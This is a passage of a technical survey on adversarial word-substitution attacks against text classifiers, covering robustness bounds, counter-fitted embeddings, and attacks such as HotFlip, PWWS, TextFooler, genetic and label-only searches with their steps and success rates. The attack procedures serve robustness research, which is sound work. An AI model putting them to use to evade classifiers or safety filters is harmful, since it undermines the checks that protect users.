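where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the move. Distance is only one of three factors. Put "topping" at $(2, 5.24)$ and it is still 4.24 from "wonderful", but its score is +1 and nothing changes. Put it at $(5, 4)$, again 4.24 away, and the score rises to +7. So distance permits a flip without ensuring one.

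In a real embedding, moving a word in most directions barely changes the prediction. A random direction in 300 dimensions is nearly at right angles to the gradient, with a cosine typically around $1/\sqrt{300} \approx 0.06$. Even a random move of 8.54, the average distance between words in the GloVe vectors that Yang and colleagues used, would cover only about half a unit along the gradient. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) use this near-orthogonality to explain why training on random noise stabilizes a classifier much less than training on worst-case changes. But an attacker can choose from hundreds of possible replacements in a long review, and a few of them will probably line up with the gradient quite well.

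### The bound, and when a word is safe

A guarantee needs an upper limit on the change. Let $K$ be the greatest length the gradient reaches anywhere on the straight line between the two vectors, and call it the steepness of the classifier. Now walk along that line in tiny steps. Each step changes the score by the gradient times the step, which is at most $K$ times the step's length, because a cosine never exceeds 1. Adding up the steps gives

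$$\lvert s(v(w')) - s(v(w)) \rvert \le K \cdot d(w, w').$$

Mathematicians call a $K$ that works for every pair of points a Lipschitz constant. *Text-CRS* (2023), which proposes a way to prove text classifiers robust, uses this inequality as a lemma. The limit on steepness has to hold along the whole line between the two words, because a classifier's score can be flat around "wonderful" and drop sharply before "topping". The gradient at "wonderful" doesn't show that drop.

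If $K \cdot d(w, w')$ is smaller than the margin $m$, the label cannot change. Any substitute closer to the original word than $m/K$ is therefore safe. For "wonderful", this distance is $1/2$. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) uses the same relation between steepness and margin to calculate how large a perturbation must be before it can change a network's prediction.

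"Topping" is 4.24 away, far outside the safe distance. The bound on the change in score is 8.49, but the actual change is 6 because part of the move is along the second coordinate, which doesn't affect the score. Moving "topping" to $(1.9, 1.1)$ reduces the distance to 0.14 and the bound to 0.28, so the prediction can't flip (the score is +0.8). This holds for any classifier that gives "wonderful" a margin of 1 and is no steeper than 2, whichever way its gradient points. Someone repairing an embedding can therefore make the distances small without considering direction.

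For real networks the steepness is hard to pin down. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, worked out a bound for convolutional classifiers that read text character by character. If $k$ is the number of characters someone inserts, deletes or replaces, the margin between two categories changes by at most

$$C \cdot M_1 M_2 \cdots M_l \cdot D \cdot k.$$

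Here $D$ is the largest distance between any two characters' vectors or the length of the longest vector, whichever is greater. Each $M_i$ limits how much layer $i$ can amplify a difference, and $C$ measures how differently the last layer weights the two categories. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that raw text is not a list of numbers and needs its own measure of distance, so the distance between texts is counted in edits.

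The formula multiplies distance in the embedding by amplification in the layers, so halving either one halves the bound. But both factors are worst cases, and few real texts come near the bound. Even with networks trained to keep the steepness low, Abad Rocamora and colleagues could prove that the label would stay correct after any single edit for only 38.8% of test articles from AG News, a collection of news in four topics. For two edits, the figure was 13.9%.

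*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives lower and upper bounds on the safe distance. The lower bound is a radius within which no replacement can change the label, and the upper bound is the distance to the nearest label-changing replacement found. For IMDB reviews and 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the lower bound for changing one word averaged 1.8% of the embedding's diameter. The upper bound averaged 95%, though that average counts every word without a known label-changing replacement as 100%.

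### Near opposites make a steep classifier

The distance between two words in the embedding affects how steep the classifier must be. "Wonderful" and "boring" have scores 2 apart and vectors 1 apart, so any classifier that gives them these scores must have a steepness of at least 2 somewhere between them. If their vectors were 4 apart, a steepness of 0.5 would be enough. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) similarly argues that if two training examples from different classes lie very close together, a classifier that gets both right must have a large Lipschitz constant near them.

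A steeper slope between "wonderful" and "boring" also makes the score of "topping" change more when the word is displaced. We can measure this by moving "boring" to $(-2, 1)$, 4 units from "wonderful", and replacing the score with the gentler $s = 0.5x$, which still gives "wonderful" +1 and "boring" −1. The table shows the score of "topping" in each of the four combinations.

| | "Boring" 1 away, steepness 2 | "Boring" 4 away, steepness 0.5 |
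|---|---|---|
| "Topping" 4.24 away | −5 | −0.5 |
| "Topping" 0.14 away | +0.8 | +0.95 |

Moving the opposite away reduces the drop in score from 6 to 1.5, but "topping" is so far from "wonderful" that the label still flips. A closer synonym at $(1, 2)$, which is 1.41 from "wonderful", would score −1 under the steep classifier and +0.5 under the gentle one, so its label would no longer flip.

Suppose a word scores $+m$, its opposite scores $-m$, and they are a distance $D$ apart. The classifier's steepness $K$ must then be at least $2m/D$, so the safe distance $m/K$ is at most $D/2$. The bound can therefore only protect a synonym that is less than half as far away as the opposite. Making the classifier more confident doesn't help, because doubling both scores also doubles the steepness. Enlarging the whole embedding doesn't help either, because the synonym moves away along with the opposite.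 In the toy example, the synonym is more than four times as far away as the opposite, so the bound can't protect it.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if examples of two classes are always at least $2r$ apart, some function with a local steepness of $1/r$ classifies every example correctly and gives the same answer for anything within $r$ of it. With $r = 0.5$, the steepness is 2 and the safe distance is 0.5, as in the example. The theorem shows only that such a function exists, and ordinary training may well find a steeper one.

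I would not want the argument about opposites to carry too much weight, one might object, and there are two good reasons for caution.

A classifier has to separate whole reviews, and a 200-word review contains plenty of other evidence, so "wonderful" and "boring" may not need such different scores. A network's output can also change steeply along the line from "wonderful" to "boring" but stay flat along most others. The network does not magnify the distance to a synonym that lies in one of those flat directions.

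La Malfa and colleagues provide some evidence from real networks by comparing GloVe with vectors learned only from the classification task. The task-trained vectors group words by the category they indicate, so "good" ends up near "nice" and away from "bad". On IMDB, with 50 numbers per word, the guaranteed radius was 5.5% of the diameter for the task-trained vectors and 1.8% for GloVe. On AG News, GloVe had the larger radius, at 0.5% against 0.2% for the task-trained vectors.

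On short film-review sentences, the two measures disagreed. The guaranteed radius was slightly smaller for the task-trained vectors, but the search found damaging replacements for fewer of the words (52% against 81%). The search also drew on thousands of neighbouring words, many of which were not synonyms. The researchers conclude that in high-dimensional GloVe, distance alone is not enough to estimate the effect of a replacement, as one would expect if direction matters.

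### Several words at once

An attacker can replace many words. Swapping them one after another and applying the bound each time gives

$$\lvert \text{total change} \rvert \le \sum_i K_i \cdot d(w_i, w'_i),$$

where $K_i$ is the steepness with respect to the word in position $i$. Suppose a review has a margin of 1 and every position has a steepness of 2. One replacement as close as the repaired "topping" can change the score by at most 0.28, but four of them could change it by 1.13, enough for a flip if all four moves point the wrong way. A distance that is safe for one word may be unsafe for several.

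Long reviews can dilute the effect. If a classifier averages the vectors of all $n$ words before scoring them, each position has only $1/n$ of the steepness, and the bound becomes

$$K \cdot R \cdot \bar{d},$$

where $R$ is the share of replaced words and $\bar{d}$ the average distance between the replaced words and their replacements. Ten replacements in a review of 200 words, each 4.24 from the original, could then change the score by at most $2 \cdot 0.05 \cdot 4.24 \approx 0.42$. But many convolutional networks keep only the strongest signal from each pattern detector, so one or two words can decide the outcome.

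Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, published examples in which one can watch the changes add up. Their attack has full access to the network. It treats the network as an encoder, which turns the text into one vector, followed by a final part that turns that vector into a label. In each round the attack

1. picks the word whose removal would most reduce the probability of the correct label,
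2. finds the nearest point on the decision boundary, where the label changes,
3. tries every synonym that WordNet lists for the word and keeps the one that moves the text's vector furthest towards that point.

The table follows two film reviews through the attack on an LSTM. A negative distance means that the text has crossed the boundary.

| Replacement | Distance to the boundary | Probability of the correct label |
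|---|---|---|
| great → smashing | 1.56 → 0.01 | 96.4% → 50.1% |
| definitely → unquestionably | 0.01 → −0.79 | 50.1% → 15.9% |
| boredom → ennui | 0.80 → 0.56 | 84.2% → 76.6% |
| save → preserve | 0.56 → 0.25 | 76.6% → 62.6% |
| unfortunately → regrettably | 0.25 → −0.14 | 62.6% → 42.9% |

In the first review, substituting "smashing" moves the text nearly to the decision boundary, and substituting "unquestionably" moves it across. "Smashing", like "topping", is British slang for "excellent" with a much more literal everyday meaning, and the network used static GloVe vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context. In the second review, no single replacement moves the text by more than 0.39, and the label changes only after all three. In another review, replacing "tedious" with "wordy" was enough to change the label, moving the text from 2.45 on one side of the boundary to 1.89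 on the other.

On IMDB, Meng and Wattenhofer's attack changed the predicted label of 96.1% of the reviews that a CNN had classified correctly, and 99.1% of those that an LSTM had. It replaced about 3% of the words, or roughly eight in a review of average length. PWWS had success rates of 89.0% and 84.1% with slightly more replacements, although Meng and Wattenhofer ran it on only 1,000 reviews and their own attack on the full test set. On AG News, their attack's success rates fell to 86.5% and 87.1%, and it replaced around 15% of the words.

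Human readers mostly still chose the original labels after the attack. Their accuracy fell from 92% to 90% on 100 IMDB reviews, but from 90% to 81% on AG News, so some of the AG News replacements probably obscured the topic.

These results show that an attack can choose synonyms effectively by how far they move a text towards the decision boundary. They are weaker evidence about distances in the embedding, because the attack measures movement after the encoder has processed the words. A large movement there could come from two distant word vectors or from an encoder that turns small differences in its input into large differences in its output.

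### Choosing replacements by the gradient

Other attacks apply the gradient estimate to the input itself. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, developed theirs mainly for classifiers that read characters. They represent each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is, and take the gradient of the loss $J$, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Replacing character $a$ with $b$ removes one 1 and adds another, so the estimated rise in the loss is

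$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}.$$

By the chain rule, this estimate equals the gradient with respect to the embedded character times the difference between the two vectors, as in the estimate for "wonderful" and "topping". One forward and one backward pass through the network give the estimate for every replacement, whereas testing each one directly would take a separate run.

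The gradient changes with the text, so HotFlip recomputes it after each replacement in a series and adds up the estimates. It also follows several promising series in parallel. On AG News, it made the network mislabel more than nine in ten articles with at least 90% confidence. A misspelling can move a word's internal representation a long way in such a network. After a one-letter change from "local" to "loral", the representation's nearest neighbours included "moral" and "coral".

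Ebrahimi and colleagues also adapted the attack to replace whole words, and tested it on a CNN that classified sentences from film reviews. They allowed a replacement only if the two words had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they excluded very common function words and different forms of the same word. With one or two replacements per sentence, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that the network had classified correctly.

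For vectors of length 1, a similarity of at least 0.8 means a distance of at most 0.63, so the low number is what the bound would predict for close words. The other restrictions and the limit of two replacements must also have contributed. Some of the 41 are debatable. In one scathing review, the attack changed "a good name for a movie" to "a terrific name", which makes the sentence more positive.

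*Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* applies the estimate to synonyms from counter-fitted vectors and allows changes to as many as a quarter of the words. For each word, the attack selects the synonym with the largest product of gradient and vector difference. It then makes the most promising replacement in the text and repeats the procedure until the label changes. It runs about 20 times faster than earlier attacks and succeeds about as often, so the straight-line approximation is evidently good enough to rank synonyms. These results support using the product, but they don't separate the effect of the gradient from that of the vector difference, since a replacement can rank highly because of either. Attackers who cannot see the gradient have to find such replacements by trial and error.

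### Adversarial training moves "good" away from "bad"

If near opposites force a classifier to be steep, then forcing a classifier to be less steep should drive opposites apart. Miyato and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. They trained an LSTM on IMDB reviews and, at each step, shifted the word vectors of a review in the direction that most reduced the probability of the correct label,

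$$r = -\epsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad g = \nabla \log p(\text{correct label}),$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the total length of the shift. The network then had to learn to classify the shifted review correctly too. A second version, virtual adversarial training, needs no labels and instead penalises any change in the output probabilities. The researchers also rescaled the vectors to a fixed average spread, because the network could otherwise have made the shifts insignificant by simply enlarging the embedding.

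Afterwards they listed the nearest neighbours of "good" and "bad".

| Training | Rank of "bad" among neighbours of "good" | Rank of "good" among neighbours of "bad" | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 4 | 0.361 |
| With random shifts | 6 | 4 | 0.377 |
| Adversarial | 19 | 36 | 0.463 |
| Virtual adversarial | 21 | 36 | 0.464 |

Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. The ranks change greatly, but the distance changes less. For vectors of length 1, an increase in cosine distance from 0.361 to 0.463 would raise the Euclidean distance from 0.85 to 0.96, about 13%. Words of similar meaning also moved closer together. The cosine distances from "great" to its 15 nearest neighbours fell from a range of 0.244 to 0.399 to a range of 0.159 to 0.331. Random shifts of comparable size had little effect on "good" and "bad", consistent with the observation that random directions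 mostly have only a small component along the gradient.

Miyato and colleagues explain that adversarial training separates "good" from "bad" because a small shift must no longer invert the meaning of a sentence. The error rate on unaltered IMDB reviews fell from 7.4% to 6.2% with adversarial training and to 5.9% with virtual adversarial training. They did not test synonym substitutions, and say they intended the method to improve ordinary accuracy, not to defend against attackers. They also reported neighbours for only a few words. Still, limiting the network's sensitivity partly corrected both kinds of misplacement without a list of synonyms or antonyms.

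## How substitution attacks find misplaced synonyms

A substitution attack takes synonyms from a source outside the classifier, such as a thesaurus. The damaging swaps are between words that this source lists as synonyms but the classifier treats differently. The attack finds these swaps by trying replacements and checking how the classifier's output changes, so it doesn't need to measure distances in the embedding.

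In an influential early attack, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, drew synonyms from vectors that they describe as "independent of the embeddings used by victim models". They attacked an LSTM that classified IMDB reviews. In a review that complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", the attack replaced the first two uses of "terrible" with "horrific" and the third with "horrifying". It also changed "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The LSTM went from 78% confident that the review was negative to 60% confident that it was positive.

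### Thesauruses, sememes and gaps in sentences

WordNet, a lexical database, is the simplest source of replacement words. Its synonym lists seldom contain opposites because people compiled them, but the lists are short, and many words have no synonyms listed. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) still takes its replacements from WordNet.

HowNet describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 sememes, which are meant to be the smallest units of meaning. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) lets one word replace another if a sense of the first has the same sememes as a sense of the second. On IMDB, this gave an average of 13.9 replacements per word, compared with 3.6 from WordNet. For "pie", HowNet gave 63 replacements, including "cake", "cheese" and "popcorn", while WordNet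 gave none.

A masked language model such as BERT provides a third kind of list. BERT was trained to predict hidden words, so an attack can hide a word in a review and use the model's predictions as candidate replacements. Two attacks from 2020, BAE and BERT-Attack, work this way. The predicted words suit the sentence but can change its meaning, since "boring" fits into "a ___ film" as well as "wonderful" does. Zang and colleagues warn that replacements chosen by a language model or by distance in a word embedding include antonyms.

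Word vectors are still a popular source of replacement words. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, use GloVe vectors to propose replacements. An attacker who wants synonyms from GloVe has to deal with the opposites among a word's neighbours, usually by counter-fitting.

### Counter-fitting

*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) developed the method for dialogue systems, where confusing "cheap" with "expensive" would send a user to the wrong restaurant. Counter-fitting moves already trained vectors $v$ to new positions $v'$, using a list of antonym pairs and a list of synonym pairs. $D$ denotes cosine distance.

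The first of three terms pushes antonyms apart:

$$\sum_{(u,w) \in \text{Ant}} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - D(v'_u, v'_w)\bigr).$$

A pair adds to this sum until its vectors are at right angles, where $D = 1$. Pushing them further apart brings no benefit. The second term pulls synonyms together, and only falls to zero when they point in exactly the same direction:

$$\sum_{(u,w) \in \text{Syn}} D(v'_u, v'_w).$$

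These two terms alone could wreck the rest of the embedding, since words on neither list might lose their old neighbours. A third term therefore preserves the original neighbourhoods:

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \in N(i)} \max\bigl(0,\; D(v'_i, v'_j) - D(v_i, v_j)\bigr),$$

where $N(i)$ contains the words that were within a cosine distance of 0.2 of word $i$ at the start. It penalises old neighbours for drifting apart but not for moving closer. The method adds the three terms with equal weight and reduces the total by gradient descent, which takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

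The toy embedding places "wonderful" at $(3, 4)$, "boring" at $(4, 3)$ and "topping" at $(-4, 3)$. "Wonderful" and "boring" have a cosine distance of 0.04, so they add 0.96 to the first term if the antonym list includes them. "Wonderful" and "topping" are at right angles, so they add 1 to the second term if the synonym list includes them. If it doesn't, nothing directly pulls "topping" towards "wonderful".

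Many real pairs are missing in this way. Mrkšić and colleagues had 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, so the average word belonged to less than one synonym pair. The synonyms came from the paraphrase database PPDB, and the antonyms from PPDB and WordNet. The lists can therefore correct only part of the neighbourhood of most words, as the nearest neighbours of three words in GloVe illustrate.

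| Word | Before counter-fitting | After counter-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

The opposites have gone, but "afford" and "BBC" are still associations rather than synonyms.

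On SimLex-999, the benchmark that measures similarity alone, counter-fitting raised GloVe's correlation with human ratings from 0.41 to 0.58. WordNet's antonyms alone raised it to 0.52 and PPDB's synonyms alone to 0.46, so separating opposites contributed more than bringing synonyms together. Paragram vectors, already trained on paraphrases, improved from 0.69 to 0.74. For comparison, an individual annotator's ratings correlated with the benchmark's at 0.78 on average.

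The adjustments also affect words outside the lists. Mrkšić and colleagues examined 17 pairs that the Paragram vectors had ranked especially badly. Counter-fitting largely corrected eight of them, five of which were on neither list, including the pair "polite" and "proper".

Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that classified reviews using 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, and they chose replacement words using GloVe vectors modified by counter-fitting. In such a setup, the synonyms that counter-fitting had to pull together are ones that GloVe had placed far apart, which makes them promising replacements for each other. Other attackers use the counter-fitted vectors that Mrkšić released, which started from Paragram vectors.

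### How an attack picks its words

Most attacks rank the words of a text by their influence on the classifier's output, list candidate substitutes for each word, filter the list, and search for a combination that changes the label. The order of these steps varies.

To rank the words, an attack can remove each one in turn and see how the output changes. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, the source of the PWWS attack, replace a word with a marker for "unknown word" and measure the fall in the probability of the correct label $y$. They call this fall the word's saliency,

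$$\sigma_i = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x \text{ with } w_i \text{ unknown}).$$

PWWS also tries every WordNet synonym of $w_i$ and notes the largest fall in probability that any of them causes, $\Delta P_i$. It then replaces words in descending order of

$$\frac{e^{\sigma_i}}{\sum_k e^{\sigma_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i,$$

until the label changes. Two saliencies in the same text can differ by at most 1, so the first factor can favour one word over another by at most $e \approx 2.7$. The damage done by the best synonym, $\Delta P_i$, can vary much more and will often decide the order.

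For names of people and places, PWWS adds a candidate that isn't a synonym but a common name of the same type that occurs only in texts from other categories. For example, it might replace a location in a sports report with one that appears only in business news. Some of the attack's success may therefore come from names associated with the wrong topic rather than from misplaced synonyms.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's output. For each word, it lists up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in counter-fitted vectors. It keeps candidates that have the same part of speech as the original word and leave the text similar to the original, as measured by a separate neural network that compares sentences. If any remaining candidate changes the label, TextFooler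 picks the one that keeps the text most similar. Otherwise, it picks the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

Both papers tested how much each step contributes. Ren and colleagues ran simpler attacks against a CNN on IMDB, using the same WordNet lists.

| Choice of synonym | Order of words | Accuracy under attack | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
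| Random | Random | 45.4% | 22.0% |
| Most damaging | As in the text | 10.0% | 15.1% |
| Most damaging | By saliency | 9.6% | 14.4% |
| Most damaging | PWWS score | 5.5% | 3.8% |

Clean accuracy was 86.6%, so even random synonyms made the CNN misclassify nearly half of the reviews it had classified correctly, although this required replacing more than a fifth of the words. Choosing the most damaging synonym accounts for most of the remaining drop in accuracy, while replacing words in a good order mainly reduces the number of replacements needed.

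The order in which an attack replaces words matters more when it can change only a limited number of them. Jin and colleagues had TextFooler pick words at random while replacing the same share of each text. BERT's accuracy under attack on short film-review sentences then rose from 11.5% to 68.3%. Most words in a sentence evidently have little influence on the label, so replacing them achieves little, however good the candidate synonyms are.

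### Searching with scores and with labels alone

PWWS and TextFooler are greedy, meaning they never reconsider a word once they have replaced it. Alzantot and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 60 altered texts. To make each new text, the algorithm picks two parents at random, favoring those that the classifier scores higher for the wrong category, and takes each word from one of the two. It then makes one more replacement in each new text and repeats the process for up to 20 generations.

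The replacements come from the eight nearest counter-fitted neighbours within a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the same limits that Yang and colleagues later used for their synonym sets. A language model then keeps the four that best fit the surrounding words. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), language-model filtering removes about 65% of the candidates on average. The genetic attack still succeeded on 97% of the IMDB reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version with the same candidates succeeded on 52% and changed 19% of the words, so exploring combinations of replacements made a large difference here.

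All three attacks rely on the classifier's output scores. For the hard-label setting, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, devised an attack that works backwards:

1. Replace up to 30% of the words with random synonyms, stopping as soon as the label changes.
2. Put original words back, starting with those that restore the most similarity, for as long as the label stays wrong.
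3. Use a genetic algorithm to find closer synonyms for the remaining replacements, again rejecting any text that returns to the correct label.

The random start is less hopeless than it sounds, given what random synonyms did to the CNN in the experiment by Ren and colleagues.

The next table summarises the four attacks. The results, taken from the original papers, are for CNNs, LSTMs and the first version of BERT, so they do not describe current language models.

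| Attack | Synonym source | Search | Access | Original result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic (Alzantot and colleagues) | Counter-fitted GloVe | Genetic algorithm | Scores | IMDB, LSTM: 97% success |
| PWWS (Ren and colleagues) | WordNet, plus names | Greedy | Scores | IMDB, LSTM: accuracy 84.9% → 2.0% |
| TextFooler (Jin and colleagues) | Counter-fitted vectors | Greedy | Scores | IMDB, LSTM: accuracy 89.8% → 0.3%; BERT: 90.9% → 13.6% |
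| Label-only (Maheshwary and colleagues) | Counter-fitted vectors | Backwards from an error, then genetic | Labels | Higher success than earlier attacks, by its creators' account |

These results are not a fair comparison of the attacks. Jin and colleagues compare TextFooler's 99.7% success rate on IMDB with the genetic attack's 97%. But the reviews in the TextFooler experiment averaged 215 words, which gave it more words to replace, while Alzantot and colleagues had limited reviews to 100 words.

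The source of synonyms also affects how often an attack succeeds. Zang and colleagues isolated this effect by using the same greedy search with each source to attack an LSTM and BERT on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences averaging 17 words. Attacks on the LSTM succeeded 69.0% of the time with counter-fitted vectors and a language-model filter, 73.3% with WordNet and 87.7% with HowNet. Against BERT, the rates were 56.2%, 64.6% and 74.8%.

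Changing the search while keeping WordNet had a smaller effect on the LSTM. The greedy and genetic searches both succeeded about 73% of the time, and particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of texts towards the best ones found so far, succeeded 79.2% of the time. The choice of search made more difference against BERT, where the success rate was 64.6% for greedy, 78.4% for genetic and 80.9% for particle swarm.

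HowNet probably did best because its lists are several times longer, as Zang and colleagues suggest. When they loosened the limits on the counter-fitted vectors, the genetic attack's success rate against the LSTM rose from 67.7% to 90.3%, but more of the altered sentences changed meaning. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that a classifier's embedding is especially bad, because the attacker may just have had more words to try.

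### When one word is enough

Some texts change label after a single word is replaced. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found that 49% of TextFooler's successful adversarial examples against BERT for short film reviews differed from the original in one word, as did 17% of those for AG News. Often the same new word worked in many texts. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly caused the classifier to label business news as technology news.

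They then measured the power of every word in BERT's vocabulary. For a word $w$, they took each correctly classified training text, tried $w$ in place of every word in turn, and counted the text if any of these changes altered the label:

$$\kappa(w) = \frac{\text{texts whose label } w \text{ can change}}{\text{all correctly classified texts}}.$$

The exact calculation took 197 hours on a graphics processor for AG News and 115 for the film reviews. On AG News, 95% of the vocabulary could change the label of at least 6.5% of the texts, and the most powerful 0.1% of words could change the label of 38.7%. On the film reviews, the corresponding figures were at least 12.4% and 49.4%.

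But $\kappa$ does not account for meaning. Replacing "wonderful" in "a wonderful film" with almost any other word could change the label, because the only evidence of praise would be gone. A high $\kappa$ for nearly the whole vocabulary may therefore reflect the words removed more than the words inserted. The words with exceptionally high $\kappa$ are harder to explain this way, since every word in the vocabulary had the same opportunities to replace an important word.

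Xu and colleagues built an attack from the 50 words with the highest estimated $\kappa$. It tries each word at every position and, among the resulting texts that change the classifier's label, picks one that reads well and stays similar to the original. With one change per text, it succeeded on 82.7% of AG News texts and 93.5% of film reviews. Estimating $\kappa$ requires the classifier's gradients, so someone with access to them has to prepare the list, but anyone can use it afterwards. The attack isn't limited to synonyms, and placing synonyms correctly would not necessarily fix the weakness it exposes, because a classifier can give too much weight to a word like "online" wherever its vector lies.

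### Reusing substitutions

In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) built reusable dictionaries of word substitutions, with separate ones for positive and negative reviews. For each of the 200 most frequent content words, they ran a modified TextFooler on IMDB reviews containing that word and recorded which substitutions changed the label. They scored a substitution, such as "brilliant" to "brainy", higher if it succeeded more often and had a larger effect on the classifier's confidence, and lower if it distorted the text too much.

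To attack a new review, the method looks up the review's words and applies the highest-scoring substitutions one by one, up to 30. Once the label changes, it reverses any that were unnecessary. Against a BERT classifier trained on 1,000 IMDB reviews, the method averaged 27.49 queries and succeeded 99.70% of the time. In the same test, TextFooler took 107 queries with a 99.0% success rate, and PWWS took 1,439 with a 97.4% success rate.

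Both headline figures apply only to that BERT model, and only after 2,000 practice attacks had refined the scores. The average excludes the queries used for the practice attacks and for building the dictionary. The table gives results with and without practice, including tests where the dictionary came from a different model than the one attacked.

| Model under attack | Source of dictionary | No practice: success, queries | 2,000 practice attacks: success, queries |
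|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | The same model | 98.51%, 29.11 | 99.70%, 27.49 |
| BERT | A similar model | 97.73%, 31.22 | 99.29%, 30.01 |
| CNN | BERT | 96.77%, 35.26 | 98.47%, 28.68 |
| Recurrent network | BERT | 96.40%, 33.64 | 99.07%, 29.08 |

The results without practice test reuse better, because the attack had not yet learned from its target. A dictionary compiled from BERT worked on more than 96% of reviews against two networks with quite different designs. If each success depended on details peculiar to one review, a dictionary compiled from other reviews and another model should have been much less useful. The fault must therefore lie partly in particular word pairs.

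Finished adversarial texts transfer less well between networks. Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a CNN and gave them to an LSTM, which still classified 84.9% correctly. The CNN correctly classified 74.9% of the reviews altered to fool the LSTM. Both networks had started from the same GloVe vectors, so if distances in that embedding determined the outcome, many more of these reviews should have fooled both. However, the weak transfer is partly due to how TextFooler works. It stops as soon as the label changes, often just past one network's decision boundary, and the other network's boundary may lie slightly further on. The dictionary attack can keep replacing words until the text crosses that boundary too.

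The gradient estimate multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two words' vectors. With static vectors, that difference is the same in every text, while the gradient depends on the surrounding words. If the same substitution does damage in hundreds of reviews, the gradient must therefore be similar in most of them. Successful reuse is evidence that the difference between the two words is stable and that the classifier responds to it consistently, but it doesn't show how much of the damage is due to the distance between their vectors. Enhos and colleagues scored word pairs by their effects but did not compare the scores with the distances between the word vectors, which would have tested this directly.

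The most effective replacement for a given word differed between BERT, the CNN and the recurrent network, so a pair can be harmful in all three models without being the most harmful choice in each. An attacker can make up for a poor ranking with a few extra queries.

The dictionaries also depend on the direction of the attack. When the substitutions that turned negative reviews positive were reversed, they shared only about 5% of their combined entries with the substitutions that turned positive reviews negative. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" could make a positive review look negative, but replacing "brainy" with "brilliant" did not necessarily make a negative review look positive. The distance between two words is the same in both directions, so distance alone can't explain this.

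One simple explanation, which Enhos and colleagues also suggest, is word frequency. "Brilliant" is common in film reviews and "brainy" is rare, so an attack has many chances to replace "brilliant" with "brainy" and few to do the reverse. Starting from the 200 most frequent words would have strengthened this imbalance. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" also swaps a common word for a rare one, which Gong and colleagues had warned about.

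## Whether the substituted words are really synonyms

Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" is an effective attack, but a film can be brainy without being brilliant. If the new word changes a review's meaning, the classifier may be right to change its label, and the changed label is not evidence against its embedding. This objection applies to nearly every success rate reported so far.

Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the label that people would give it. Such claims are still common. For example, *RTD-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial texts, says that word-level attacks best balance stealth, success and preserved meaning. When other researchers asked readers about the altered texts, the readers judged them much less favourably.

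### What readers made of the replacements

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested TextFooler against BERT and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues against an LSTM. For each combination of attack and dataset, they drew 100 successful adversarial examples and had ten crowd workers judge each one. The workers saw the original and altered text side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers had set 4 ("agree") as the minimum for a valid example. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

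TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and "a grating, emaciated flick" to "a grates, lanky flick". An automatic grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples, 32% of the genetic attack's, and 38% overall.

People's judgments of substituted words depend heavily on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked how "similar" two passages are tend to give high marks to any two that share most of their words. In the first test run for *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. GloVe places these two words close together because they fit the same contexts, and the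 researchers had to add a note explaining to workers that this isn't enough to preserve meaning.

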